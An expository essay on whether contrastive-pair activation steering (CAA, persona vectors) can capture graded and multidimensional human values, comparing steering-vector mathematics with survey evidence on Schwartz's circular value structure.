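# Can contrastive-pair steering represent graded and multidimensional values?

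## How contrastive-pair steering works

Contrastive-pair steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. An experimenter collects pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as an answer that flatters the user and one that disagrees, measures how the model's internal state differs between the two texts in each pair, and averages those differences. Adding the average to the model's internal state while it answers new questions tends to strengthen the trait, and subtracting it tends to weaken the trait. Early experiments mostly targeted traits like refusal or sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whatever the facts. Some recent ones target human values such as achievement and benevolence.

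Values are an awkward target for contrastive-pair steering because each pair of texts contrasts only two things. A person can hold a value strongly, weakly or somewhere in between, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges the basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Whether the method can represent these degrees and this circular arrangement depends on how it changes the numbers inside the model.

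### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer replaces the word with an ID number (1777 in this example), and a lookup table replaces the ID with a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

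An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B Chat, which is often used in steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). Just as two coordinates specify a point on a map, these 4,096 numbers specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations using distances, angles and directions.

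Each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives instead of replacing them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. It is a convenient place to intervene because anything an experimenter adds at layer 13 carries through to layer 14 and beyond, mixed with the model's own computations. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

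### From one pair to many

The simplest version uses a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first to get a vector. They multiplied this vector by a number they called the injection coefficient and added the result to the activations of a new prompt, "I hate you because". The model continued the prompt with an insult when the vector was not added, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when it was. They named the technique activation addition.

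A single pair gives a noisy steering vector because "Love" and "Hate" differ in many ways besides sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues noted that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and they used hundreds of pairs instead of one. Most later work uses or modifies their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA).

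Contrastive-pair steering begins with two-option questions about a trait, such as corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or modification. In one question, a user proposes to make the model speak in more slang and asks for its consent; option A consents and option B declines. The experimenter makes two texts from the question that are identical except for the final letter, which gives the corrigible answer in one and the other answer in the other. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue from that letter, it usually went on to justify the answer it had been given, which suggests that a single letter is enough to convey the trait.

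The experimenter then runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the answer letter: h⁺ for the text that shows the trait, h⁻ for the text that shows its opposite. With N pairs, the steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Subtracting one text's activations from the other's largely cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the topic of the question. Averaging the results tends to cancel accidental differences that vary from pair to pair. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. If one pair gives (3, 1) and (1, 1), its difference is (2, 0). If another gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), its difference is (2, −2). The average of the two differences is v = (2, −1).

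Every layer yields its own v, so the experimenter has to choose one. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each layer's vector and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the effect peaked around layer 13. Very early layers seem to lack a usable representation of the behaviour. In the researchers' plots of activations for refusal, refusing and complying answers overlapped at layer 9 and separated abruptly at layer 10. The best layer varies between models. Raj scanned the layers for the same seven behaviours and picked 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has only 28 layers.

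Finally, the experimenter adds the vector to the activation h at every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The steering coefficient α sets the strength and sign of the steering. In the two-number example, an activation of (0, 5) becomes (1, 4.5) at α = 0.5 and (−1, 5.5) at α = −0.5. Panickssery and colleagues presented a model with the view that people should eat only dessert. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2, the model's response called this a great idea, and at α = −2 it did not recommend the diet. They kept the coefficient within a limited range because large values made the text worse.

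A coefficient of 1 does not correspond to a fixed amount of the trait. Its effect depends on the length of v, which varies between behaviours, so Panickssery and colleagues and Raj both rescale their vectors to a common length before applying them. The effect also depends on how large activations already are at the chosen layer, so Raj reports the size of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation size there, which allows comparisons between models. This fraction still measures only the size of the intervention, and testing is needed to find out how sycophantic or benevolent the model becomes.

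### Representation engineering and persona vectors

CAA belongs to a wider programme that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had set out two months earlier in *Representation Engineering*. They distinguished between reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling the model by changing them. To read a concept, they showed the model various texts, asked it about "the amount of" the concept in each, and looked for the direction along which the activations differed most. The position of a new activation along that direction then served as a score. To control the model, they could add the same direction to its activations, but they noted that a fixed vector pushes every activation the same way regardless of the input. CAA has the same drawback. Vectors computed separately for each input worked considerably better in their tests but required more computation.

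In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues automated the creation of contrastive pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an experimenter needs only a plain-language description of a trait, and can use the resulting vector to monitor, strengthen or suppress it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model writes one set of answers when prompted to act out the trait and another when prompted to do the reverse. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it shows the intended persona and on how coherent it is. The experimenter discards answers that score below a threshold, averages the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers in each set, and subtracts one set's average from the other's to get the vector.

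The recipe uses the judge's graded score only to filter answers. Mildly and flagrantly malicious answers that pass the threshold count equally in the average. Persona vectors therefore still rely on two-way labels, as CAA does, but without its answer letters.

### Concepts as directions

All of these methods assume that models store concepts as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". Researchers now call it the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It counts 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

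Steering towards a chosen strength requires distance along the trait's direction to track the amount of the trait. Braun splits an activation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and takes the length of the first part as the trait's strength. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) sets a similar condition, that the position along the direction should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property. CAA moves that position smoothly, since adding αv shifts the activation along v by exactly α times the length of v. But this does not guarantee that halfway along means half as much of the trait, or that the later layers, which are not linear, will turn an intermediate position into intermediate behaviour.

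There is decent evidence that models represent some concepts in order along a line. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found linear representations of American political viewpoints, with similar viewpoints closer together. But the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every concept this way, is false. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists exceptions, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form, that models represent some concepts linearly, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts.

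Lee and colleagues complain that steering researchers often assume the hypothesis to justify their tools. They want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and to say whether they mean that the concept can be read from the activations or that the model actually uses it to produce its output. That seems the right standard for values too. A clean direction for refusal in one model is weak evidence that benevolence has one, and even weaker evidence that the directions for benevolence and achievement are at the proper angle to each other.

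### Labels, intervention and test

People sometimes describe contrastive steering as binary, which could refer to the labels on the training texts, the intervention, or the test of whether steering worked. Any of these can be binary when the others are not.

CAA labels each text as showing either a trait or its opposite, but the contrast can also be with a neutral text. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs for 20 human values in which one answer expresses the value and the other is neutral. Labels can also be graded. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) generates 406 fictional characters with numerical scores on the Big Five personality traits and fits directions to the scores by regression. Graded labels improve the information used to find a direction, but the result is still a straight line through activation space.

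The intervention in CAA is continuous, because α can take any value. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes mathematically how the model's output changes as α goes from very negative to very positive. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) uses five fixed coefficients along one direction and calls this graded steering, although the grades set only the strength of the intervention and have no meaning of their own. Zou and colleagues sometimes use an all-or-nothing intervention instead, deleting the part of an activation that lies along a direction, with no coefficient to adjust.

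The usual test is a two-option question. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the trait. For corrigibility in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this average was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no steering, and 0.83 with the vector added. These numbers measure the model's preference between two fixed answers, not degrees of corrigibility. A model that scores 0.5 may split its probability evenly between full consent and flat refusal and never produce a qualified reply. Raj's version of the score explicitly excludes a third answer, because it rescales the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one.

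Rating free text is a better way to measure intermediate levels of a trait. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score open answers from 1 to 10, and Raj used a scale from 0 to 4. The choice of test can change the result. In Raj's free-text ratings, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the score slightly above the unsteered level. A method trained on two-way labels may therefore still allow graded control, but changing the steering coefficient gradually does not guarantee that the trait will change gradually.

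### Three questions about values

Whether contrastive pairs can represent values comes down to three questions, and a method could succeed at one and fail at another.

The strength question is whether the method can set a value to a middle strength. It can if some coefficient makes the model's replies reliably show moderate concern for a value such as tradition across different prompts. A mix of strongly traditional and strongly untraditional replies that is moderate only on average would not count.

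The relations question is whether contrastive-pair steering can reproduce how values support and oppose each other. Someone who cares about achievement is more likely to care about power too, and less likely to put universalism (concern for all people and for nature) first. If a model's values have the same structure, steering towards achievement should also strengthen power and weaken universalism. Some overlap between steering vectors is therefore the goal for values, although engineers generally want vectors at right angles so that changing one trait doesn't affect the others, and Braun lists overlap between directions as a defect.

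Can it reach a chosen combination of values? The obvious way to try is to add two vectors at once:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

The combination question is separate from the other two. Unless v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, the second term also moves the activation along v₁, by an amount that grows with α₂ and with the overlap between the vectors. For two conflicting values the overlap should be negative, so each addition partly cancels the other. An experimenter who wants a model high on both achievement and universalism, as some people are, has to work against the conflict between those values, even though the previous question is whether the method preserves that conflict.

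## What surveys show about the structure of human values

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, matters more to some people than to others, and guides what they do and approve of. He explains in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) that security and independence fit this definition, but thirst and a fondness for blue ties do not. He had already published the full theory, with evidence from 20 countries, in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). The theory lists ten values and explains how they support and oppose each other.

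### Ten values and two oppositions

Schwartz derived the list from three demands that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, meets the second and third, because people cannot deal with each other smoothly unless they restrain harmful impulses. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

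| Value | Goal | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
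| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |

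The broad groups form two oppositions. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and dominance, opposes self-transcendence, which is concern for others. Openness to change opposes conservation, which here means keeping things as they are. Neighbouring values share a motive, whether or not they belong to the same group. Stimulation and self-direction both involve an interest in novelty, for example, and security and power both involve controlling threats. Tradition and conformity have so much in common that Schwartz put them in the same wedge of the circle, with tradition further out.

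Values conflict because the same action can serve some values and work against others. Someone who works long hours to get ahead has less time for friends who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity and security but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. These conflicts are practical rather than logical. "Freedom" and "obedience" are not antonyms, and a person can sincerely endorse both, though the two conflict when a boss asks for something objectionable.

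Schwartz regards the boundaries between the ten values as a matter of convenience. Motives blend into each other around the circle like colours on a colour wheel, and a researcher could divide the circle into more or fewer values.

### Recovering the circle from questionnaires

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 specific values, such as social justice. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). He preferred ratings to rankings because a ranking forces people to put one value above another even when they consider the two equally important. His later Portrait Values Questionnaire suits people with little schooling better. Respondents read a sentence or two about a person, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and choose one of six answers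 to "How much like you is this person?" Both questionnaires therefore record degrees, unlike the two-option questions used to build CAA's steering vectors.

The ratings first need a correction, because some people call nearly everything important and others stay near the middle of the scale. Suppose Anna rates achievement, benevolence and tradition at 6, 5 and 4, and Ben rates them at 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting each person's own average (5 for Anna, 3 for Ben), which researchers call centring, gives both of them +1, 0 and −1. Schwartz argues that centring is essential when comparing people, because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values and so on their relative importance. Another common correction is to keep the original ratings and control for each person's average statistically.

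The next step is multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of correlations into a map. The researcher calculates how strongly the ratings of each pair of values correlate across people, and a program then arranges the values as points so that highly correlated ones lie close together. Schwartz used a version that fits only the rank order of the correlations, not their sizes. A number called Stress measures how badly the distances on the map fit the data. Zero is a perfect fit, and as a rule of thumb, 0.10 is good and 0.20 is fair.

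A circular map is weak evidence by itself, because multidimensional scaling tends to arrange even equally dissimilar items in rings. The order of the values around the circle is a stronger test, because ten values can be arranged in 181,440 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same order, and the theory predicts only one.

Schwartz made a separate map for each of 97 samples from 44 countries. The samples included 25,863 people, mostly schoolteachers and university students. He divided each map into wedges and counted how many swaps of neighbouring values were needed to produce the predicted order, with moving tradition behind conformity counted as half a swap. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. In all but one sample, the number was significantly lower than random orders would give. Openness was opposed to conservation in 96 samples, and self-enhancement to self-transcendence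 in 94.

The evidence for the two oppositions is considerably stronger than the evidence for the exact order of the ten values. All ten values had their own wedge in only 29% of samples. In another 39%, eight had their own wedge and the other two were mixed together. Schwartz expects neighbouring values to mix because he thinks that motives form a continuum, but allowing for this makes the theory harder to disprove. He also drew the wedges after seeing the maps, and accepted one if at least 70% of the items in it belonged to the right value.

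The fit also varies between societies. It was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. In European Social Survey data, the contrast between growth and self-protection values explained 22% of the variance in answers in Austria in 2002, but less than 5% in Romania, Turkey and Ukraine. The questionnaires may account for part of the poor fit. Among Black South Africans and 12-year-old Ugandan girls, Schwartz found that the portraits gave a much clearer structure than the abstract list had given in those countries, although a few values were still not clearly separated. The choice of questionnaire cannot explain the European differences, because the European Social Survey uses portraits.

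### Nineteen values and uneven spacing

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues treated values as a continuum and divided it into 19 narrower values. They split self-direction into thought and action, for example, and security into personal and societal. They also added humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. These finer distinctions can be useful. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal security tended to see immigration as harmful, while concern for personal security did not predict their views.

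The researchers tested the new list on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. At least 17 of the 19 values had their own region of the map in 80% of the samples, and almost all the items fell into the four broad groups. But benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of the predicted order in all 15 samples, except that tolerance, one part of universalism, stayed next to self-direction in three. That consistency rules out noise, so the predicted order is wrong at that point, at least with this questionnaire. Because the reversal is within self-transcendence, it leaves the two oppositions intact.

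Schwartz and colleagues also warn, in a footnote, that the distances between values around the circle may be unequal, so two values that look opposite in the diagram are not necessarily the ones that conflict most. This matters when comparing the circle with the angles between steering vectors. In an ideal circumplex, the correlation between two traits equals the cosine of the angle between them. Ten evenly spaced values would be 36 degrees apart, with correlations of 0.81 between neighbours and −1 between direct opposites. Human values fit this pattern only roughly, and Schwartz's maps cannot establish exact angles because they reflect the rank order of the correlations. A fair test of a language model would check for the right order and oppositions, not for 36-degree spacing.

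The circle can be checked without drawing a map. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz reasons that if an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the remaining values should fall steadily along both sides of the circle between the two. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, report how religiousness correlates with the ten centred values among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. The highest correlation is with tradition, at 0.30, and the lowest is with hedonism, at −0.18. Between them, the correlations never rise along either side. They are 0.02, 0.01, −0.13 and −0.14 for benevolence, universalism, self-direction and stimulation on one side, and 0.12, 0.11, −0.04 and −0.04 for conformity, security, power and achievement on the other.

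### Two ways to agree with a statement

Scoring a value by averaging ratings involves an assumption about how people answer. It suits a dominance model, in which more of the trait always makes agreement more likely. "It is important to me to be rich" is an item of this kind. The more someone cares about power, the likelier they are to agree, and nobody disagrees because they care about power too much. A standard version of the model gives the probability of agreement as

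P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's position, b is the position at which agreement is a coin toss, and a sets how sharply the answer depends on θ. With a = 1, a person three units below b agrees 5% of the time and a person three units above it 95% of the time.

A strict traditionalist would reject the statement "I keep some of my family's customs and drop others" because they keep more customs than it describes, and someone indifferent to tradition would reject it because they keep fewer. An ideal-point model fits such an item better because it makes agreement most likely when the statement is close to the person's own position and less likely on either side.

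The generalized graded unfolding model is a widely used ideal-point model. In its simplest form, with only "agree" and "disagree" as answers, it assumes four hidden responses, since a person can agree or disagree from below the item's position or from above it. Let d be the person's position minus the item's. The four responses then have these relative weights:

- disagree from below: 1
- agree from below: e^(α(d − τ))
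- agree from above: e^(α(2d − τ))
- disagree from above: e^(3αd)

Here α is the sharpness and τ sets the width of the zone of agreement. The probability of agreeing is the sum of the two "agree" weights divided by the sum of all four. With α = 1 and τ = −2, a person exactly at the item's position agrees 88% of the time, and a person three units away in either direction agrees 28% of the time.

Votes in parliaments can follow the same pattern. A moderate climate bill may lose votes from members on the left who find it too weak and members on the right who find it too strong. A dominance model treats the shared "no" as evidence that the two groups hold similar positions, so someone at one extreme can get a moderate score. An ideal-point model allows for members voting alike for opposite reasons.

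Psychologists disagree about how often personality items work this way. In 2006 Stephen Stark, Oleksandr Chernyshenko, Fritz Drasgow and a colleague argued that ideal-point models described answers to an established personality test at least as well as dominance models did, even though the test's makers had built it on dominance assumptions. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark went further in 2010, arguing that Louis Thurstone was right to measure attitudes with ideal points in the 1920s, and that Rensis Likert had popularized a simpler method, adding up ratings, that rested on a wrong picture of how people answer. Some replies accepted the argument for attitudes but not for personality. Others pointed out that Likert's method had worked well enough in practice and that good items for the middle of a scale are hard to write.

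This dispute matters for graded values because values questionnaires contain few items that describe moderate concern. Schwartz's portraits mostly describe people who care a great deal about something, and almost everyone who cares more about it will rate the portrait as more like themselves. Such data can show that people hold a value to different degrees, but they can hardly show whether moderate concern for tradition is just a smaller amount of strong concern or a position with its own characteristic opinions, such as the view that some customs should be abandoned.

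### The circle within one person

The American psychologist Clyde Coombs extended the ideal-point idea from single items to whole sets of preferences. Suppose options A, B, C and D stand at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a person at 2.2 prefers whatever is closer. That person ranks them B, C, A, D, the order you get by folding the line at 2.2 and reading outwards from the fold. Coombs called his method unfolding because researchers use it to try to recover the original line from nothing but many people's preference orders.

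Unfolding also works in two dimensions, with the values arranged in a circle and each person at a point among them. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's ...*, describe that point as a compromise. Moving closer to achievement generally means moving away from benevolence, so the geometry itself imposes the trade-off. The computer turns each rating into a dissimilarity δ, for example by subtracting it from the top of the scale, and looks for the positions that minimise

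Σ (δ − b·d)²

where d is the distance between a person and a value on the map, b is a scaling factor, and the sum runs over every person and every value.

This allows a stricter test than a map of correlations, which contains no people at all. Achievement and benevolence could correlate negatively across a population even if hardly anyone experienced a conflict between them, say because two subcultures teach different values. Borg and Bardi therefore worked with Schwartz to find out whether the circle exists within individuals. They fitted the unfolding model to centred ratings from five samples:

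- 327 British psychology students
- 69 British university students of various subjects
- 2,261 people representative of the British population
- 151 American adults
- 75 university students in Iran, who answered in Farsi

The study used three versions of Schwartz's questionnaires across five samples. The model does not require a circle, but the values formed one in every sample, largely in the predicted order, with the people scattered inside it. The model fitted most individuals well, but not all, and the order had local exceptions, as in the correlation maps. The study is good evidence that a typical adult's ratings follow the circle, but weaker evidence that they do so because the person feels torn between opposing values, since someone could also have absorbed a ready-made set of priorities from parents or a religion.

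Many of the exceptions are young, and children often give high ratings to values on opposite sides of the circle. Their values seem to become more coherent as they come to understand them. Data on 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultures suggest that this incoherence causes their values to change. That would support Schwartz's explanation, that the circle results from living with conflicts between values, over the explanation that it reflects only the meanings of the words.

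The sociologist Helmut Klages raised a different objection. In German surveys, he and his colleagues found a large group they called active realists, who gave high ratings both to duty and security and to self-actualization and social engagement. In some studies this was the most common type, although Schwartz's circle puts many of these values far apart. Borg and colleagues reply that the circle only limits how values compare with a person's own average. Someone who rates everything highly, including opposed values, has nearly equal centred ratings and so falls near the middle of the circle. This answers the objection, but only because the theory is about centred ratings. A model that is high on both achievement and universalism, the combination from the previous section, is therefore consistent with the human pattern if all its other values are high as well.

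### Centred or raw scores

Centring itself makes some values correlate negatively. Because each person's ten centred scores must add up to zero, one can rise only if others fall, and if all ten vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, or about −0.11. Negative correlations are uncommon in the raw scores. In the six samples that Borg and Bardi examined (the five above and the 29-country survey), between 76% and 100% of the correlations between values were positive. People who care more than average about one value also tend to care more about most of the others.

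The ten values form a rough circle whether or not scores are centred, though centring improves the fit. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, Stress, a measure of misfit, ranged from 0.045 to 0.155 for centred scores and from 0.076 to 0.229 for raw ones.

Unfolding raw ratings requires a third dimension to recover the circle of values. In the sample of 69 students, a two-dimensional map had a passable Stress of 0.170 but showed no circle. In three dimensions, Stress fell to 0.137 and the circle reappeared. It was almost flat, with 97.4% of the variation in the positions of the ten values lying in a single plane. The third dimension mostly reflected each person's average rating, and people with lower averages were further from the plane of the circle.

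The dispute is mainly about whether that average means anything. Schwartz treats it largely as a habit of answering that researchers should remove. Borg and Bardi think it partly measures "value-guidedness", or how much people live by values at all. In the 29-country survey, it correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. But someone who habitually ticks the agreeable end of a scale would do so on those questions too, so these correlations cannot settle the dispute. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre the scores, but recommend at least looking at the raw ones.

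The dispute makes "more achievement" ambiguous as a description of steering. It could mean that a model values achievement more in absolute terms while its other values stay the same, or that it ranks achievement higher relative to its other values. The circle describes relative priorities, so an experimenter who measures each value separately on an absolute scale may see no opposition between achievement and universalism, even in a model whose priorities are structured exactly like people's.

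### When a person's values change

All of this evidence compares values at a single moment, whereas steering changes them. The nearest human parallel is *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, in which Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) followed four groups of people over time to see whether, when one value rises, its neighbours also rise and its opposites fall.

The researchers subtracted each person's earlier score for each value from the later one and looked for structure in the changes. They also mapped changes in the rank order of each person's values, once freely and once with the values confined to the regions the theory assigns to the four broad groups. If the theory is right, the restriction should raise Stress only a little.

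| Participants | Time between surveys | Stress, free map | Stress, restricted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 secondary-school students in and around Germany | 9 months | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 British undergraduates | About 1 year | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 British undergraduates | 3 months | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 135 Australian adults | About 2 years | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In three of the studies, the restriction barely worsened the fit. It worsened the fit more in the three-month study, where changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated negatively (−0.26) even though the two values are neighbours on the circle. The results deviated from the circle in other ways too. Achievement belonged to neither opposition in the one-year study, and among the Australians, changes in concern for equality and peace went together with changes in security. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four studies,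 as they did later in the test of the 19 values.

Bardi and colleagues conclude that when a value rises, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. The pattern is real but modest, since two underlying factors accounted for 33% to 36% of the variance in the changes, and the two largest factors in any set of ten variables, even unrelated ones, would account for at least 20%. Most of the change in people's values over these months and years was unrelated to the circle.

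Three of the studies also used centred scores, so the rises and falls had to balance. The researchers reply that centring does not determine which values fall, since a rise in achievement could be balanced by a fall in hedonism just as well as by a fall in benevolence. This is a good answer to the objection that the pattern is an artefact. The results are still not evidence about absolute importance, because the fourth study, in which people picked the most and least important values from short lists, also measured only priorities.

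The researchers' explanation is that inconsistent changes are uncomfortable. Someone who starts to care more about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn whenever a boss makes an objectionable request, and after enough of these episodes will come to care less about one of the two values. This should take time, which would fit the weaker result after three months, although one small study is weak evidence.

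An experiment by Gregory Maio and colleagues, which Bardi and colleagues describe, is closer to steering because the experimenters deliberately changed one value. On average, other values in the same broad group moved in the same direction, and values in the opposite group moved the other way. This happened within a single laboratory session, so the slow resolution of conflicts cannot be the whole explanation. People seem to have the links between values already. A steered language model would need something similar, since adding a vector to its activations leaves no time to learn that two values conflict.

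## What a difference between two averages can and cannot encode

CAA reduces hundreds of training texts to the difference between two averages. Averaging discards everything else about the texts, including how widely they spread around each average. Whether the remaining difference can capture degrees, middle positions or a circle depends on how the model encodes the value. The small numerical cases below show why, using invented numbers that illustrate the mathematics and are not findings about language models.

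### Shifting a value and setting it

Suppose a model encodes concern for tradition as a position on a straight line, with indifference at −1, moderate concern at 0 and strong concern at +1. If the traditional texts average +1 and the indifferent ones average −1, the difference between the averages points along the line, and adjusting the steering coefficient can move an activation any distance along it. With this encoding, two-way labels still allow graded control, and the training texts need not include a moderate one, because moderate concern lies on the line between the extremes.

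*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyzes an idealized case in which one fixed shift turns every negative response into a positive one. The average difference recovers that shift, but other ways of finding a direction often do worse in this case. The direction in which activations vary most may be entirely different, and a trained classifier finds roughly the right direction but gives a vector that is much too short.

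Adding a fixed steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount along a line, so it can't bring activations that start at different points to the same chosen point. Suppose three prompts start at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the experimenter wants all three at 0.3. They would need different shifts of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2.

| Starting position | After a constant shift of 0.3 | Shift needed to reach 0.3 |
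|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The constant shift leaves the prompts as far apart as they were. To bring them all to a target t, the shift has to depend on where each one starts:

h′ = h + (t − θ)v

Here v has length 1 and θ is the activation's current position along v. Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while using a set point moves every activation to the same position t along v. Contrastive pairs can supply the direction for both methods. A set point also requires the experimenter to measure θ for every activation and decide which t counts as moderate. With only two-way labels, the best guess for t is halfway between the averages.

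Some familiar interventions are already set points. *MidSteer* (2026) describes erasing a concept by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction, which moves all three prompts to 0. Subtracting twice that part reflects them around 0, so −0.5 becomes 0.5 and vice versa. Erasure does not necessarily make a model moderate, because position 0 need not mean moderate concern. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that activations are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction. If indifferent texts were at 2, moderate ones at 3 and strongly traditional ones at 4, erasure would move an activation to 0, far past indifference.

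*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with an adjustable target. It applies the formula above only to tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary between, say, honest and dishonest activations, so it works as a floor and not a true set point. With the boundary at 0 and the target at 0.3, the prompt at −0.5 would move to 0.3, and the one at 0.5 would stay where it was. *RAPTOR* (2026) similarly calculates the smallest coefficient that raises a classifier's estimate to a chosen probability, and adds nothing if the estimate is already high enough. It has a mirror-image rule for lowering the estimate. Holding a value at a moderate level would require both rules at once.

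Shifts that depend on the input seem practical. In tests on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, Herbster and colleagues found that their conditional methods restored honesty and compassion about as well as a constant shift, with less damage to general abilities and less repetition in long conversations. However, they were aiming for strong honesty rather than a moderate amount.

A constant shift can also produce unequal results from equal starting points. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures a concept by the cosine of the angle between an activation and the steering direction. Using the angle makes sense because, in seven models, classifiers trained only on the directions of activations detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity almost as well as classifiers trained on the full activations. Classifiers trained only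 on the lengths of activations did little better than chance.

Suppose the steering direction is (1, 0) and two activations are (0, 4) and (0, 8), which both have a cosine of 0 with that direction. Steering with a coefficient of 3 moves them to (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.6, and (3, 8), with a cosine of about 0.35. The longer activation needs a coefficient of 6 to reach 0.6. One method that Aparin and Gaintseva tested solves for the right coefficient at each token.

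Adding the vector also lengthens the first activation, from 4 to 5. Rotating the activation to the same angle without changing its length avoids this, but at a target cosine of 0.7 it badly damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text. Allowing the rotated activations to be 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. The steering coefficient therefore controls both the angle and the length, but only the angle seems to correspond to the amount of the concept.

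### When moderation is the trait

An experimenter could instead treat moderation as the trait and contrast moderate texts with extreme ones. Suppose the moderate texts are all at 0, half the extreme texts are at −1 and the other half are at +1. Both groups average 0, so the steering vector is zero and has no effect at any coefficient.

Turning an indifferent text into a moderate one takes a shift of +1, and turning a strongly traditional text into a moderate one takes a shift of −1. Each pair contains the correct shift for its starting text, but averaging the pairs cancels the shifts. A constant vector cannot moderate both kinds of text because it shifts every input in the same direction, whereas a set point can push them in opposite directions.

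Unequal numbers of extremists at the two ends make the problem worse by hiding it. If three quarters of the extremists are at +1, the extremists average 0.5 and the vector is −0.5. This looks like a moderation vector but encodes only "less traditional". It would move moderates away from the middle and make indifferent texts more extreme, but it would appear to work if most of the test prompts were traditional.

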